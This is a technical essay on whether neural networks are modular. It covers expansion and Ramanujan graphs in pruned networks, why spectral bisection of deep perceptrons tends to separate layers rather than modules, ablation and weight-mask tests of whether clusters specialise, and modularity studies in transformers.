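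Ramanujan graphs are expanders with nearly the best possible eigenvalues. If every node has d edges of weight 1, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is d. The graph is Ramanujan if the others are at most 2√(d − 1) in absolute value, apart from the eigenvalue −d that occurs in any graph made of two layers. Each adjacency eigenvalue μ corresponds to an eigenvalue 1 − μ/d of the normalised Laplacian, so

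λ2 ≥ 1 − 2√(d − 1)/d

Pruning 90% of the connections between two layers of 256 neurons leaves each neuron with about 26. If those connections formed a Ramanujan graph with d = 26, λ2 would be at least 0.62, and every cut would sever at least 31% of the smaller side's volume.

In *A Study on the Ramanujan Graph Property of Winning Lottery Tickets*, Pal, Biswas and colleagues (2022) looked for the Ramanujan property in "winning tickets", which are sparse subnetworks with nearly the accuracy of the full network. They treated each layer of weights as a separate graph, with the layer's inputs on one side and its outputs on the other, and used average degrees because pruning leaves neurons with different numbers of connections. They distinguished three successive ranges of pruning, in which all, some or none of the layers had the property, and found that test accuracy differed between the ranges.

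Heavier pruning reduces both accuracy and expansion, so the two could fall together even if expansion had no effect on accuracy. Hoang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Pruning at Initialization through the Lens of Ramanujan Graph*, controlled for this by comparing methods that remove the same share of connections before training. In ResNet-34 and VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the usual Ramanujan measure of expansion rose with the share of connections kept, but it didn't predict which method would give the best accuracy at a given share. The researchers also showed that maximising this measure can produce graphs that are essentially random.

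Uneven degrees explain part of the problem. The standard criterion bases its limit on the average degree, but the largest eigenvalue of an uneven graph can be well above that average. The limit is then too strict, and the graphs that satisfy it tend to look random. Hoang and colleagues proposed applying the criterion to subgraphs with even degrees and averaging the results. This version did track the ranking of the pruning methods, though less well when more connections remained.

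Later work has continued to use expansion to guide the design of sparse networks. *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance* (2024) reports that pruned recurrent networks with expander properties keep the accuracy of the unpruned network. In *Sparse Network Initialization Using Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs*, Biswas et al. (2024) built sparse networks as Ramanujan graphs before training and reached accuracy comparable to earlier methods that prune before training. *Sparse Neural Architectures via Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs* still describes expansion as strongly correlated with the performance of sparse networks. For large language models, *EGGS-PTP* (2025) draws on expander construction to guarantee that every input and output neuron keeps at least one connection.

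These findings are compatible with the shuffle tests. Random graphs are usually good expanders, so a network can be somewhat easier to divide than its shuffled copies and still be hard to divide. This is true of the pruned perceptrons, where about 70–74% of a typical part's weight connects it to other parts. If expansion helps accuracy, pruning for accuracy should favour a large λ2 within each layer of weights rather than the small λ2 that would indicate a sparse cut.

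But Pal, Hoang and their colleagues measured expansion one layer at a time, which doesn't determine λ2 for the whole network. If every layer of weights is an expander, a cut that runs from input to output severs a large share of the weight at every layer. Separating the early layers from the late ones severs weight at only one layer, which can be a small share of the total in a deep network.

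## Does a cut into two find modules or layers?

Plain spectral bisection makes two parts, but most of the shuffle tests on neural networks used 12. When Filan and colleagues divided networks into two parts, the difference between trained networks and their shuffled copies disappeared. They trained 40 perceptrons on digits or pictures of clothing, half of them with dropout, then pruned them and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. With two parts, no network had a lower n-cut than all its copies. The digit networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 0.333, slightly above the 0.330 of their shuffled copies. With four parts, seven of these ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their copies, and with seven or ten parts all ten did.

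The two-part cuts are also much sparser than the others. In the same digit networks, about 17% of a part's connection weight leaves it when there are two parts, compared with 50% for four parts and 71% for ten. So the sparsest division of these networks is one that persists when the weights are randomly rearranged. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their main results hold for any number of parts that isn't too small, but they don't explain why small numbers are an exception. Neither their study nor Filan's dissertation describes what the two parts contained.

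The algorithm probably separated the early layers from the late ones. This is an inference from the layer sizes, and the study didn't test it.

### Depth alone makes λ2 small

Consider a network with L layers of equal width, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the adjacent layers with the same weight. It has no modules, because all the neurons in a layer are interchangeable. Number the layers from 0 to L − 1, and suppose that an eigenvector gives every neuron in layer k the same entry xₖ. The weighted average of a neuron's neighbours must equal 1 − λ times its own entry, so

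(xₖ₋₁ + xₖ₊₁)/2 = (1 − λ)xₖ

for the inner layers. The first layer has neighbours on one side only, so x₁ = (1 − λ)x₀, and the last layer has a matching condition.

Cosines solve these equations. Because cos((k − 1)θ) + cos((k + 1)θ) = 2 cos θ cos kθ, setting xₖ = cos kθ satisfies the conditions for every layer but the last, with λ = 1 − cos θ. The last layer's condition holds only if θ is a multiple of π/(L − 1). The smallest nonzero choice gives

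λ2 = 1 − cos(π/(L − 1))

which is also the value for a chain of L single nodes. Rombach, in *MATH 395 Spectral Graph Theory*, credits Butler and Chung with the general result behind this, that the eigenvalues of a suitably collapsed graph all belong to the full graph. The remaining eigenvectors of the uniform network have entries that add up to zero within each layer. Every neuron's neighbours then average zero, so these eigenvalues are all exactly 1. For four or more layers, the Fiedler vector is therefore the cosine, which is constant on each layer and changes sign halfway through the network.

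λ2 is 0.19 with 6 layers, 0.04 with 12 and 0.017 with 18. When the number of layers L is even, the cut through the middle of the network has a conductance of 1/(L − 1), which is 0.20, 0.09 and 0.06 for these three depths.

### The arithmetic for the study's perceptrons

The perceptrons in the study had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. If the weights have the same average size in every layer, each connection can count as one unit of weight. There are then 784 × 256 = 200,704 units between the inputs and the first hidden layer, 65,536 between each pair of adjacent hidden layers, and 2,560 between the last hidden layer and the outputs. Pruning the same share of every layer scales these numbers equally, so it doesn't affect the n-cut.

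| Cut just after | Weight cut | Volume of early side | Volume of late side | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 200,704 | 200,704 | 599,040 | 1.335 |
| Hidden layer 1 | 65,536 | 466,944 | 332,800 | 0.337 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 65,536 | 598,016 | 201,728 | 0.434 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 65,536 | 729,088 | 70,656 | 1.017 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 2,560 | 797,184 | 2,560 | 1.003 |

The best cut between layers comes after the first hidden layer. Its n-cut is 65,536/466,944 + 65,536/332,800 = 0.140 + 0.197 = 0.337, close to the 0.333 of the trained digit networks. The clothing networks averaged 0.319 without dropout and 0.312 with it. The n-cut falls to 0.312 if the first layer's weights are on average 25% larger than the others, so a modest difference in weight size between layers would account for these lower values.

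The spectral algorithm would choose the same cut. In this idealised network λ2 is 0.203, and the Fiedler vector's entries are 0.40 for the inputs, 0.31 for the first hidden layer, and −0.19, −0.62, −0.80 and −1 for the layers after it. The first eigenvector is constant, so with two clusters k-means depends only on these entries, and its best solution also separates the inputs and first hidden layer from the rest. The next eigenvalue is 0.894, so the rule of looking for a large gap between eigenvalues would give two groups, even though the network has no modules.

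Shuffling the weights within each layer leaves the total weight between every pair of layers unchanged. The cut after the first hidden layer therefore has the same n-cut in the trained network and in all 320 shuffled copies, so it can't give the trained network a lower n-cut than the copies.

This would also explain why larger numbers of parts give a clear result. In the idealised network, only one eigenvector with a low eigenvalue describes depth. Sparse and uneven weights spread the eigenvalues at 1 in both directions, and some should fall below 0.894. From the third eigenvector onwards, the algorithm would then mostly use the arrangement of weights within layers, which shuffling destroys.

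### How well does the explanation fit?

If the cut fell exactly between layers, the trained networks and their shuffled copies would have identical n-cuts. They differ slightly, by at most 0.009 among the digit and clothing networks (0.332 for digit networks trained with dropout, against 0.323 for their shuffled copies). Some neurons must therefore be on the opposite side of the cut from the rest of their layer, in the trained networks, the shuffled copies or both.

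The 2020 version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, also includes 20 perceptrons of the same size trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 18 of them beat all their shuffled copies when cut into two parts. The average difference was 0.007 without dropout and 0.018 with it. Without dropout, nine of ten networks passed with two parts but only one of ten with four, the reverse of the pattern for digits. Uneven neurons could produce these differences, though the layer totals can't. If a neuron in the second hidden layer has heavy incoming weights and light outgoing ones, moving it to the early side lowers the weight of the cut. Shuffling scatters each neuron's weights across its layer, so the copies have fewer such neurons. Networks may therefore pass the two-part test more because of uneven neurons near the boundary than because of modules.

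More direct evidence comes from a clothing network that the 2020 study divided into ten clusters. Five of the clusters contain more than 98% of the first hidden layer. The other five contain about 85% of the second hidden layer and all of the third and fourth, and one of them includes 46%, 53% and 41% of those three layers. So the strongest boundary in the ten-way division is roughly between the first and second hidden layers, where the arithmetic predicts a cut into two would fall. However, this evidence is from a single network, divided into ten clusters rather than two.

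The two-part case would be easy to check directly. humancompatibleai's *nn-clustering-pytorch* library can train a ReLU network, cluster its graph and compare it with shuffled versions. The only added step would be to count how many neurons from each layer fall on each side of the cut.

If the explanation is right, we can conclude little from the null result about whether these perceptrons contain two modules. A cut between layers separates different steps of the computation, since the late layers work on the output of the early ones. But we could draw that boundary from the architecture, without the trained weights.

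### How separate would two modules have to be?

A small change to the uniform network shows when bisection would find modules instead of layers. Suppose every layer is split into two halves, and each neuron has a share ε of its connection weight going to the opposite half of the adjacent layers. The halves then form two modules that run from input to output. If a vector is 1 on one module and −1 on the other, the average entry over each neuron's neighbours is 1 − 2ε times the neuron's own entry. The vector is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2ε, which is also the n-cut between the modules.

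The eigenvalue for depth is still 1 − cos(π/(L − 1)), so the Fiedler vector separates the modules only if 2ε is smaller than this.

| Layers | Conductance of the middle cut between layers | Largest ε at which the Fiedler vector marks the modules |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| 12 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| 18 | 0.059 | 0.009 |

With 18 layers, two modules would have to exchange less than 1% of their connection weight for bisection to find them. Bisection can also miss modules even when separating them gives the better cut. Suppose ε is 0.05 in a network with 12 layers. Separating the modules severs 5% of each side's volume, while cutting through the middle layers severs 9%. But the Fiedler vector follows depth, because the eigenvalue for depth (0.04) is smaller than the one for the modules (0.10). Length has the same effect in a long chain of nodes.

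The same calculation works for layers of unequal width. In the study's perceptrons, separating two modules would give a lower n-cut than separating the layers if the modules exchanged up to about 17% of their weight, but the Fiedler vector would mark the modules only if they exchanged less than about 10%. Modules that exchanged 15%, for example, would have an n-cut of 0.30, lower than the 0.337 for the cut between layers, but bisection would still separate the layers.

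Depth also complicates attempts to train networks to be modular. Filan and colleagues tested their penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues with small perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. After pruning, the average n-cut for 12 parts was 5.51 with the penalty and 7.11 without it. But the average for the shuffled copies also fell, from 7.43 to 6.31. Since shuffling destroys any arrangement into groups, this drop of about 1.1 must come from changes in the weight values. One such change would be to shrink the total weight between two layers, which lowers λ2 because a cut between those layers then severs less weight. The penalty did widen the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles, from 0.32 to 0.80, and raised the number of networks that passed from four to seven out of ten. Average test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

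### When a few neurons come loose

The near-zero n-cuts of some networks trained with an L2 penalty reflect the opposite failure, in which the partition splits off tiny, loosely connected groups of neurons instead of making a balanced cut through the middle. These networks were divided into 12 parts, and the n-cut is a sum over the parts, so it can be near zero only if almost no weight leaves any part. Eleven of the parts could be tiny groups of this kind, with nearly all the neurons in the twelfth.

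Very little weight can produce this result. Suppose two neurons in adjacent layers share a connection of 0.1, and their connections to all other neurons total only 0.001. The pair has a volume of 0.201, and about 0.5% of it leaves the pair. Eleven such pairs and a large remainder would give an n-cut of about 0.055. That low score would be a correct measurement of the graph, but it would come from 22 neurons that the rest of the network hardly uses.

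Filan and colleagues retrained the affected networks. Researchers could instead remove the loose groups and divide what remains, which would keep the original networks in the sample. Adding a weak edge between every pair of nodes, as Zhang and Rohe studied, would also penalize cuts that separate small groups. It would not help prevent a cut between layers, because both sides of that cut are large.

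### Methods that allow for layers

One remedy is to examine the eigenvectors after the Fiedler vector. In the 12-layer network with ε = 0.05, the lowest eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.14, so the third eigenvector marks the modules. *Diffusion-Guided Renormalization of Neural Systems via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes a similar order in a network of excitatory and inhibitory cells with built-in communities. The Fiedler vector separates the two types of cell, and features of the communities appear in the next four eigenvectors. In a layered network, vectors that are nearly constant on each layer describe depth, and a researcher can set them aside. In a deep network, however, the modules may appear only after several eigenvectors for depth.

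A more direct method tightens the balance condition in the minimisation, which usually requires only that Σ dᵢxᵢ = 0 over the whole graph. Requiring the sum to be zero within every layer rules out vectors that are constant on each layer but still allows a vector that splits every layer in the same proportion. The lowest remaining score is a lower bound on the n-cut of any division that takes the same share of every layer's volume. This method suits modules that run the whole length of the network but could miss one that occupies only a few layers.

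Hod and colleagues avoid long chains by clustering one layer at a time. For each layer, they build a graph from its connections to the layers just before and after it. Collapsing each of these three layers into a single node always gives the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, whatever the widths of the layers. The eigenvalue for depth is then 1, and two modules of the kind described above have a lower one whenever ε is less than one half. However, each layer gets its own clusters, and the method does not match a cluster in one layer with its continuation in the next. They also cluster the whole network at once, but split each cluster by layer before analysing it. To compare the two methods fairly, they give each layer the same number of clusters in both.

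Comparing the perceptrons with random graphs that have no layers can make layers look like modules. After pruning, the perceptrons have about 44 connections per neuron. A random graph with that many edges per node but no layers would have a λ2 of about 0.7, so none of its cuts could have an n-cut below that. Against such graphs, the perceptrons' two-part n-cut of 0.33 would look like strong evidence of modules. Shuffling within layers avoids this mistake because it preserves the layers.

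The same idea can be built into the graph itself. For neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next, let sᵢ be the total weight from i to the next layer, tⱼ the total weight into j from i's layer, and m the total weight between the two layers. Replacing each edge weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ − sᵢtⱼ/m leaves the difference between the actual weight and the weight expected from the two neurons' totals. In the uniform network, every difference is zero, so depth no longer favors any cut. In other networks, some of the new weights are negative, so the Cheeger bound no longer applies.

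The result of any method can be checked by recording how much of each layer's volume falls on each side. The total balance isn't enough. In the study's perceptrons, the cut after the first hidden layer divides the volume 58% to 42%, which looks reasonable, but the early side has all of the first two layers and none of the other four. Two modules that run from input to output would each have a substantial share of every layer, while a loose fragment would have almost nothing in any layer.

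## Do clusters found from the weights do separate jobs?

Shuffle tests and n-cuts concern only a network's weights. Hod and colleagues tested whether weakly linked parts also do different things by clustering the neurons of image classifiers, switching off one group at a time and recording the damage to performance. They used spectral clustering with 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, and then split every cluster by layer. The split ensured that no group was just "the early layers", but it also meant that they tested slices of clusters rather than whole clusters.

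For each group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They skipped groups that had only one neuron or filled a whole layer.

### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues started from an ideal modular network, in which the overall task needs every sub-task, a single group carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one. Removing a group from such a network would lower its accuracy, and the neurons in a group would respond to related features. They call the first property importance and the second coherence, and they measured them in four ways:

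- Accuracy drop (importance): set all the weights into and out of the group to zero, and record how much accuracy falls.
- Class range (coherence): record the fall in accuracy for each class separately, and subtract the smallest fall from the largest.
- Visualisation score (coherence): adjust the pixels of an image to excite the group as strongly as possible, and record the total size of its neurons' responses.
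- Output entropy (coherence): show the network that image, and record how widely it spreads its guesses over the classes.

Suppose removing one group from a digit classifier lowers accuracy by 40 points on 3s and has no effect on the other digits. If all ten digits are equally common, the group's accuracy drop is 4 points and its class range is 40. If removing a group instead lowers accuracy by 40 points on every digit, its accuracy drop is 40 points and its class range is 0.

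### Two ways to compare clusters with random groups

The Fisher statistic is based on how each group ranks, from 1 to 20, against its 19 random counterparts. First place becomes p = 0.025, second place 0.075, and so on up to 0.975 for last place. The statistic is the average of −ln p over all the groups in a network. First place contributes 3.69 and last place only 0.03, so a few top-ranked groups can raise the average a lot. If the clusters were no different from random groups, the expected value would be 0.98.

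The effect measure compares the size of a group's score, x, with the average score of its random counterparts, μ. It is 2x/(x + μ), averaged over the groups. It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference. For a single group, a value of 1.2 means the score is 1.5 times the random average.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree when groups differ greatly in importance. In a hypothetical set of ten groups, removing any one of four reduces accuracy twice as much as removing the average random group, and each of the four ranks first in its comparison with random groups. Removing any one of the other six reduces accuracy only a seventh as much as removing the average random group, and each of those ranks last. The Fisher statistic is then 1.49, well above chance, because an unusual number of the groups matter a great deal, but the effect measure is 0.68, well below chance, because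 most of them hardly matter.

### Important clusters, but rarely for particular classes

The table gives results for clusters that Hod and colleagues found from the weights of the whole network. Each cell shows the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure.

| Network | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
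| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | not tested |

In all five networks that the researchers ablated, unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster was more important than a random group only in the MNIST perceptron and VGG-16. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, the effect measure of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage of a random group, and the imaginary example above shows how this can occur alongside a Fisher statistic of 1.50. The pattern didn't depend much on the number of clusters. This network's Fisher statistic and effect measure were 1.85 and 0.91 with 8 clusters, and 1.63 and 0.74 with 12.

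The damage from removing clusters was mostly less concentrated on particular classes than the damage from removing random groups. VGG-16 gives the clearest evidence, because removing its clusters lowered accuracy more than removing random groups did, but spread the loss more evenly across classes. A low class range is weaker evidence where removing the clusters barely lowered accuracy, since every class then loses about zero. The CIFAR-10 VGG is an exception. Its Fisher statistic of 2.12 for class range is far above chance, so removing some of its clusters hurt some classes much more than others, although removing the typical cluster did not.

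The visualisation scores were above chance in every network except the small convolutional one, but the effects were small. In VGG-16, the typical cluster's score was about 9% higher than a random group's. The images that activated the clusters did not make the networks favour one class. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters were coherent with respect to input features but not class labels.

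They also clustered the neurons by activations, joining two neurons by a heavy edge if their responses rose and fell together across a validation set of images, separate from the test images. Overall, these clusters did no better than the ones from weights. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.89 with activations and 2.54 with weights. Activations had their largest advantage in the visualisation scores of the CIFAR-10 VGG, where the statistic was 2.34, compared with 1.46 for weights. This measure may be biased towards activation clusters, because neurons that respond together are easier to excite with one image.

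Hod and colleagues also clustered the first layer of perceptrons trained on the two-digit addition task. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, more so than random groups did. This resembles the left-hand and right-hand digit readers that a modular network would have. But first-layer neurons connect directly to pixels, so clustering by weight should tend to group neurons that take input from the same side. The researchers didn't remove these clusters to see whether the networks then misread only one digit.

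### Other reasons for a cluster to be important

The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in how heavily their neurons connect. Clustering might put a layer's heavily connected neurons in one group and its nearly idle neurons in others. Removing the first group would then do unusual damage, and removing the others would do almost none. This would produce a high Fisher statistic and a low effect measure, as in the CIFAR-10 VGG, even if the clusters did not do separate jobs.

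Redundancy is another possible cause. If several neurons do the same thing, a cluster may contain all of them, so removing it destroys the function, while removing a random group of the same size leaves some copies behind. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy can't explain everything, because clustering by activations should group copies more easily, yet the resulting clusters weren't reliably more important. They also trained VGGs without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have fewer redundant neurons. The Fisher statistic for importance fell from 1.50 to 1.27 but stayed above chance, and the effect measure rose from 0.68 to 1.03. Their published visualisation results for these networks repeat the ablation results digit for digit, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear whether the coherence result also holds for them.

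Hod and colleagues present clustering as a way to pick out groups of neurons for closer study. They say that importance and coherence may not be strong proxies for a function that people can understand, and that their method doesn't identify a group's sub-task or how groups relate to each other. In the abstract of a later workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, the same researchers (Casper, Hod and colleagues) make a stronger claim, describing image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The ablation results support a weaker statement, that clustering by weight finds more important groups than chance would. They don't include a double dissociation between clusters.

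### What ablation can miss

Ablation can also make a group look less important than it is. In the earlier example of two identical digit classifiers whose outputs the network averages, removing either one leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Ablation therefore assigns each an importance of zero, although each does the whole job. It would reveal what they do only if both were removed together.

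Other parts of a network can also compensate for a disabled part without being copies of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another attention layer's effect on the output increased. This makes it unclear whether the layer responsible for the behaviour is the one that produces it in the intact model or the one that makes up for the loss.

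Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates for the loss of a single attention head. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the fall in the correct next token's score with the amount the head had added directly to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Compensation occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the prediction improved.

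Possibly 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains, even if no other component takes over the head's job.

A newer explanation is that much of the compensation is present before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models that judged statements true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the opposite answer). The contribution of a later neuron to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

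E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the neuron responds to the core. A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight. It opposes the core in the intact model and stops opposing it when the core's signal disappears. Of the 81 neurons and combinations of neurons that the core could affect, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core.

For example, suppose the core adds 3 to the correct answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 1, leaving a lead of 2. Removing the core's signal also removes the opposition, so the lead falls by only 2, to zero. The experimenter then underestimates the core's contribution of 3, even though nothing new has switched on. The evidence comes from language models, but ablating clusters in any network could lead to the same error.

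### Starting from the function

Researchers can also choose a function first and then look for the weights that carry it out. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with weight masks. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on one subtask. The mask either kept or deleted each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. It couldn't rescale them, because that could change the function the network computes. The weights it kept are the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps the rest, which tests whether the other subtasks need them.

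In one experiment, a network received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to output the last two digits of *a + b* and *c + d*. The table shows its accuracy on the two sums with different sets of weights. Random guessing would give 1% accuracy. An LSTM is a network that feeds its activations back into itself over several steps.

| Weights kept | Ordinary network: first sum | Ordinary network: second sum | LSTM: first sum | LSTM: second sum |
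|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for the first sum | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything else | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Module for the second sum | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Everything else | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation, nearly perfect in the LSTM. Both modules perform addition, so the networks learned the same operation twice instead of using one adder for both sums. In another experiment, the networks either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two modules shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

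They also explain why clustering neurons could miss such modules. Two functions can use different weights but pass through the same neurons, which then act only as "wires". Spectral clustering divides the neurons, whereas a mask selects individual weights. Two masks can share no weights and still both use every hidden neuron, in which case no division of the neurons separates them.

Csordás and colleagues also found class-specific weights in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the networks misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. The spectral clusters, by contrast, were mostly no more specific to classes than random groups. But training a mask without aeroplanes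 favours suppressing that answer, since it is always wrong on the nine remaining classes. Some of the deleted weights may therefore have served several classes.

### Do different measures of function agree?

If functional modules depend on how a researcher measures function, there is no single set of modules for the clusters to match. Hod and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network that illustrates this problem. The network outputs the last digit of the sum of two digits. It has 20 inputs (ten for each digit), 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Each hidden neuron detects one pair of digits. For example, the neuron for 3 and 4 is active only for that pair and connects to the output for 7.

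If we group the hidden neurons by their effects on the output, we get ten groups, one for each answer, so the neurons for 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 are in the same group. Grouping by the covariance of their activations gives no groups, because exactly one neuron is active for each input and, when all pairs of digits are equally common, any two neurons have the same covariance.

If every connection in the weight graph has weight 1, the left digits, right digits and answers have interchangeable positions. Dividing the neurons by left digit, by right digit or by answer therefore gives equally good cuts. λ2 is 0.42 and occurs 27 times, so the Fiedler vector can be any mixture of these divisions.

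Lange and colleagues compared eight ways of grouping the neurons in each hidden layer of 249 trained networks. The networks classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Four of the groupings used upstream measures of similarity, based on neurons' responses to inputs, and four used downstream measures, based on their effects on the outputs or the loss. Measures of the same kind usually gave similar groups, but upstream and downstream measures agreed very little with each other. Training narrowed this gap only slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence that training had created modules.

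Dropout raised the modularity scores more than any other technique, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower them. The neurons within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy could supply the same information when dropout removed a neuron. The number of groups barely changed. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout made the networks in Filan and colleagues' study easier to divide.

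An earlier method combined the two kinds of similarity. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each hidden neuron by a list of its correlations with every input and output, and grouped neurons with similar lists. The input and output correlations did not always match. In a digit classifier, one cluster responded to an area shaped like a 9, but its activity was associated mainly with the answer 2. In a network that predicted vegetable prices, the three main clusters had similar correlations with the outputs but used different inputs. The method gives a grouping for every possible number of clusters, and Watanabe notes that there is no criterion for deciding which grouping method represents the network best.

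### Later tests in transformers

Researchers have since looked for functional groups in language models, mostly by starting from activations. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, selected neurons in the language model Mistral 7B by comparing their activity on one kind of text with their activity on a broad sample. They removed enough neurons to lower next-token prediction accuracy on that kind of text by about 20%. Removing the neurons for computer code lowered accuracy on code to 78% of normal and left accuracy on biology at 99%. Removing the neurons for biology lowered accuracy on biology to 78% and left accuracy on code at 100%. The selection for philosophy papers was less specific, and removing those neurons lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%.

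Pochinkov and colleagues then compared the selected neurons with clusters they had made from the weights alone, by grouping neurons in each layer with similar incoming weights. The selected neurons were concentrated in fewer clusters than in a model with random weights. The match was "clear but incomplete", and was weaker in Mistral's middle layers than near the input and output. This is evidence that weights carry information about function, but it is not evidence about sparse cuts, because neurons with similar incoming weights may not be strongly connected to each other.

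Other results show why importance isn't enough to establish separate functions. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling ten functional networks, which together contain less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, did far more damage than disabling 15% of the neurons at random. In *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), removing the neurons selected for knowledge in a Llama model, or for translation in Mistral, significantly damaged every other function tested, so those neurons matter to more than one function.

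Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped parts of Llama models by the skills that pruning experiments linked them to. Each group had its own mix of skills, but the groups didn't match standard categories such as memory or language. Further training of only the group linked to a set of skills changed its weights a lot, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training an equally large random selection of parts.

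Li and colleagues compared the strength of connections between attention heads in different layers with the similarity of the heads' activity. The correlation across pairs of heads was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M and 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small.

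Groups based on activity did partly match function. Earlier researchers had used interventions to find 26 heads, with seven different roles, that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Li and colleagues grouped the heads by their activity on ordinary text and compared the groups with these roles, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Their groups scored 0.37 to 0.41, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the role labels. They didn't test whether groups based on weights would recover the roles.

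Weights were a better guide in the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied. They measured how closely the core's outgoing weights aligned with each later neuron's incoming weights, and compared this with the size of γ, the neuron's measured response to the core. The rank correlation was 0.73 across the four models. However, the alignment predicts only the size of the response, not whether the neuron reinforces or opposes the core. A weight graph built from absolute values doesn't distinguish these cases either.

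## Do weakly linked parts of a network specialise?

The clusters that Hod and colleagues ablated were barely separate. In a pruned digit classifier, about three quarters of a typical cluster's connection weight leads to other clusters, so it isn't very surprising that removing one rarely had a distinctive effect. A fairer test would take a network built or trained to have a sparse cut and check whether the two sides do different jobs.

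### Two modules that need to share one bit

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) designed a network whose work should be easy to divide between its two modules of 100 neurons each. Within a module, every neuron connects to every other, and the activations feed back over five time steps. Each module receives its own handwritten digit as input. They varied the fraction p of the 10,000 possible links in each direction between the modules, from a single link each way to all of them.

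The network must return one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore process its own digit and send the other module only that digit's parity, which takes one bit.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- Bottleneck: pass each module's output through five neurons, retrain only the final readout to name one of the digits, and record its accuracy.
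- Weight mask: find the 5% of the network's weights that best identify one digit, and count how many of them lie in each module.
- Correlation: keep one digit the same while the other varies, and record how similar the module's activations stay.

The later version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. It uses modules of 25 neurons and replaces the first two measures. In one new measure, a separate network, called a probe, is trained to read each digit from one module's activations. In the other, a readout is trained on both modules together, and then one module is silenced. Each measure is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1, and a module's score is the difference between its results for the two digits. For example, if a probe reads a module's own digit 95% of the time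 and the other digit 55% of the time, where guessing would give 10%, the rescaled results are 0.94 and 0.50, and the module scores 0.44. If the other module's results are the same with the two digits swapped, the whole network also scores 0.44 out of a possible 1.

To describe how separate the modules are, both versions use Q, a standard measure from network science. It is the share of links that fall inside modules, minus the share expected if the links were placed at random among neurons with the same degrees. For this network

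Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

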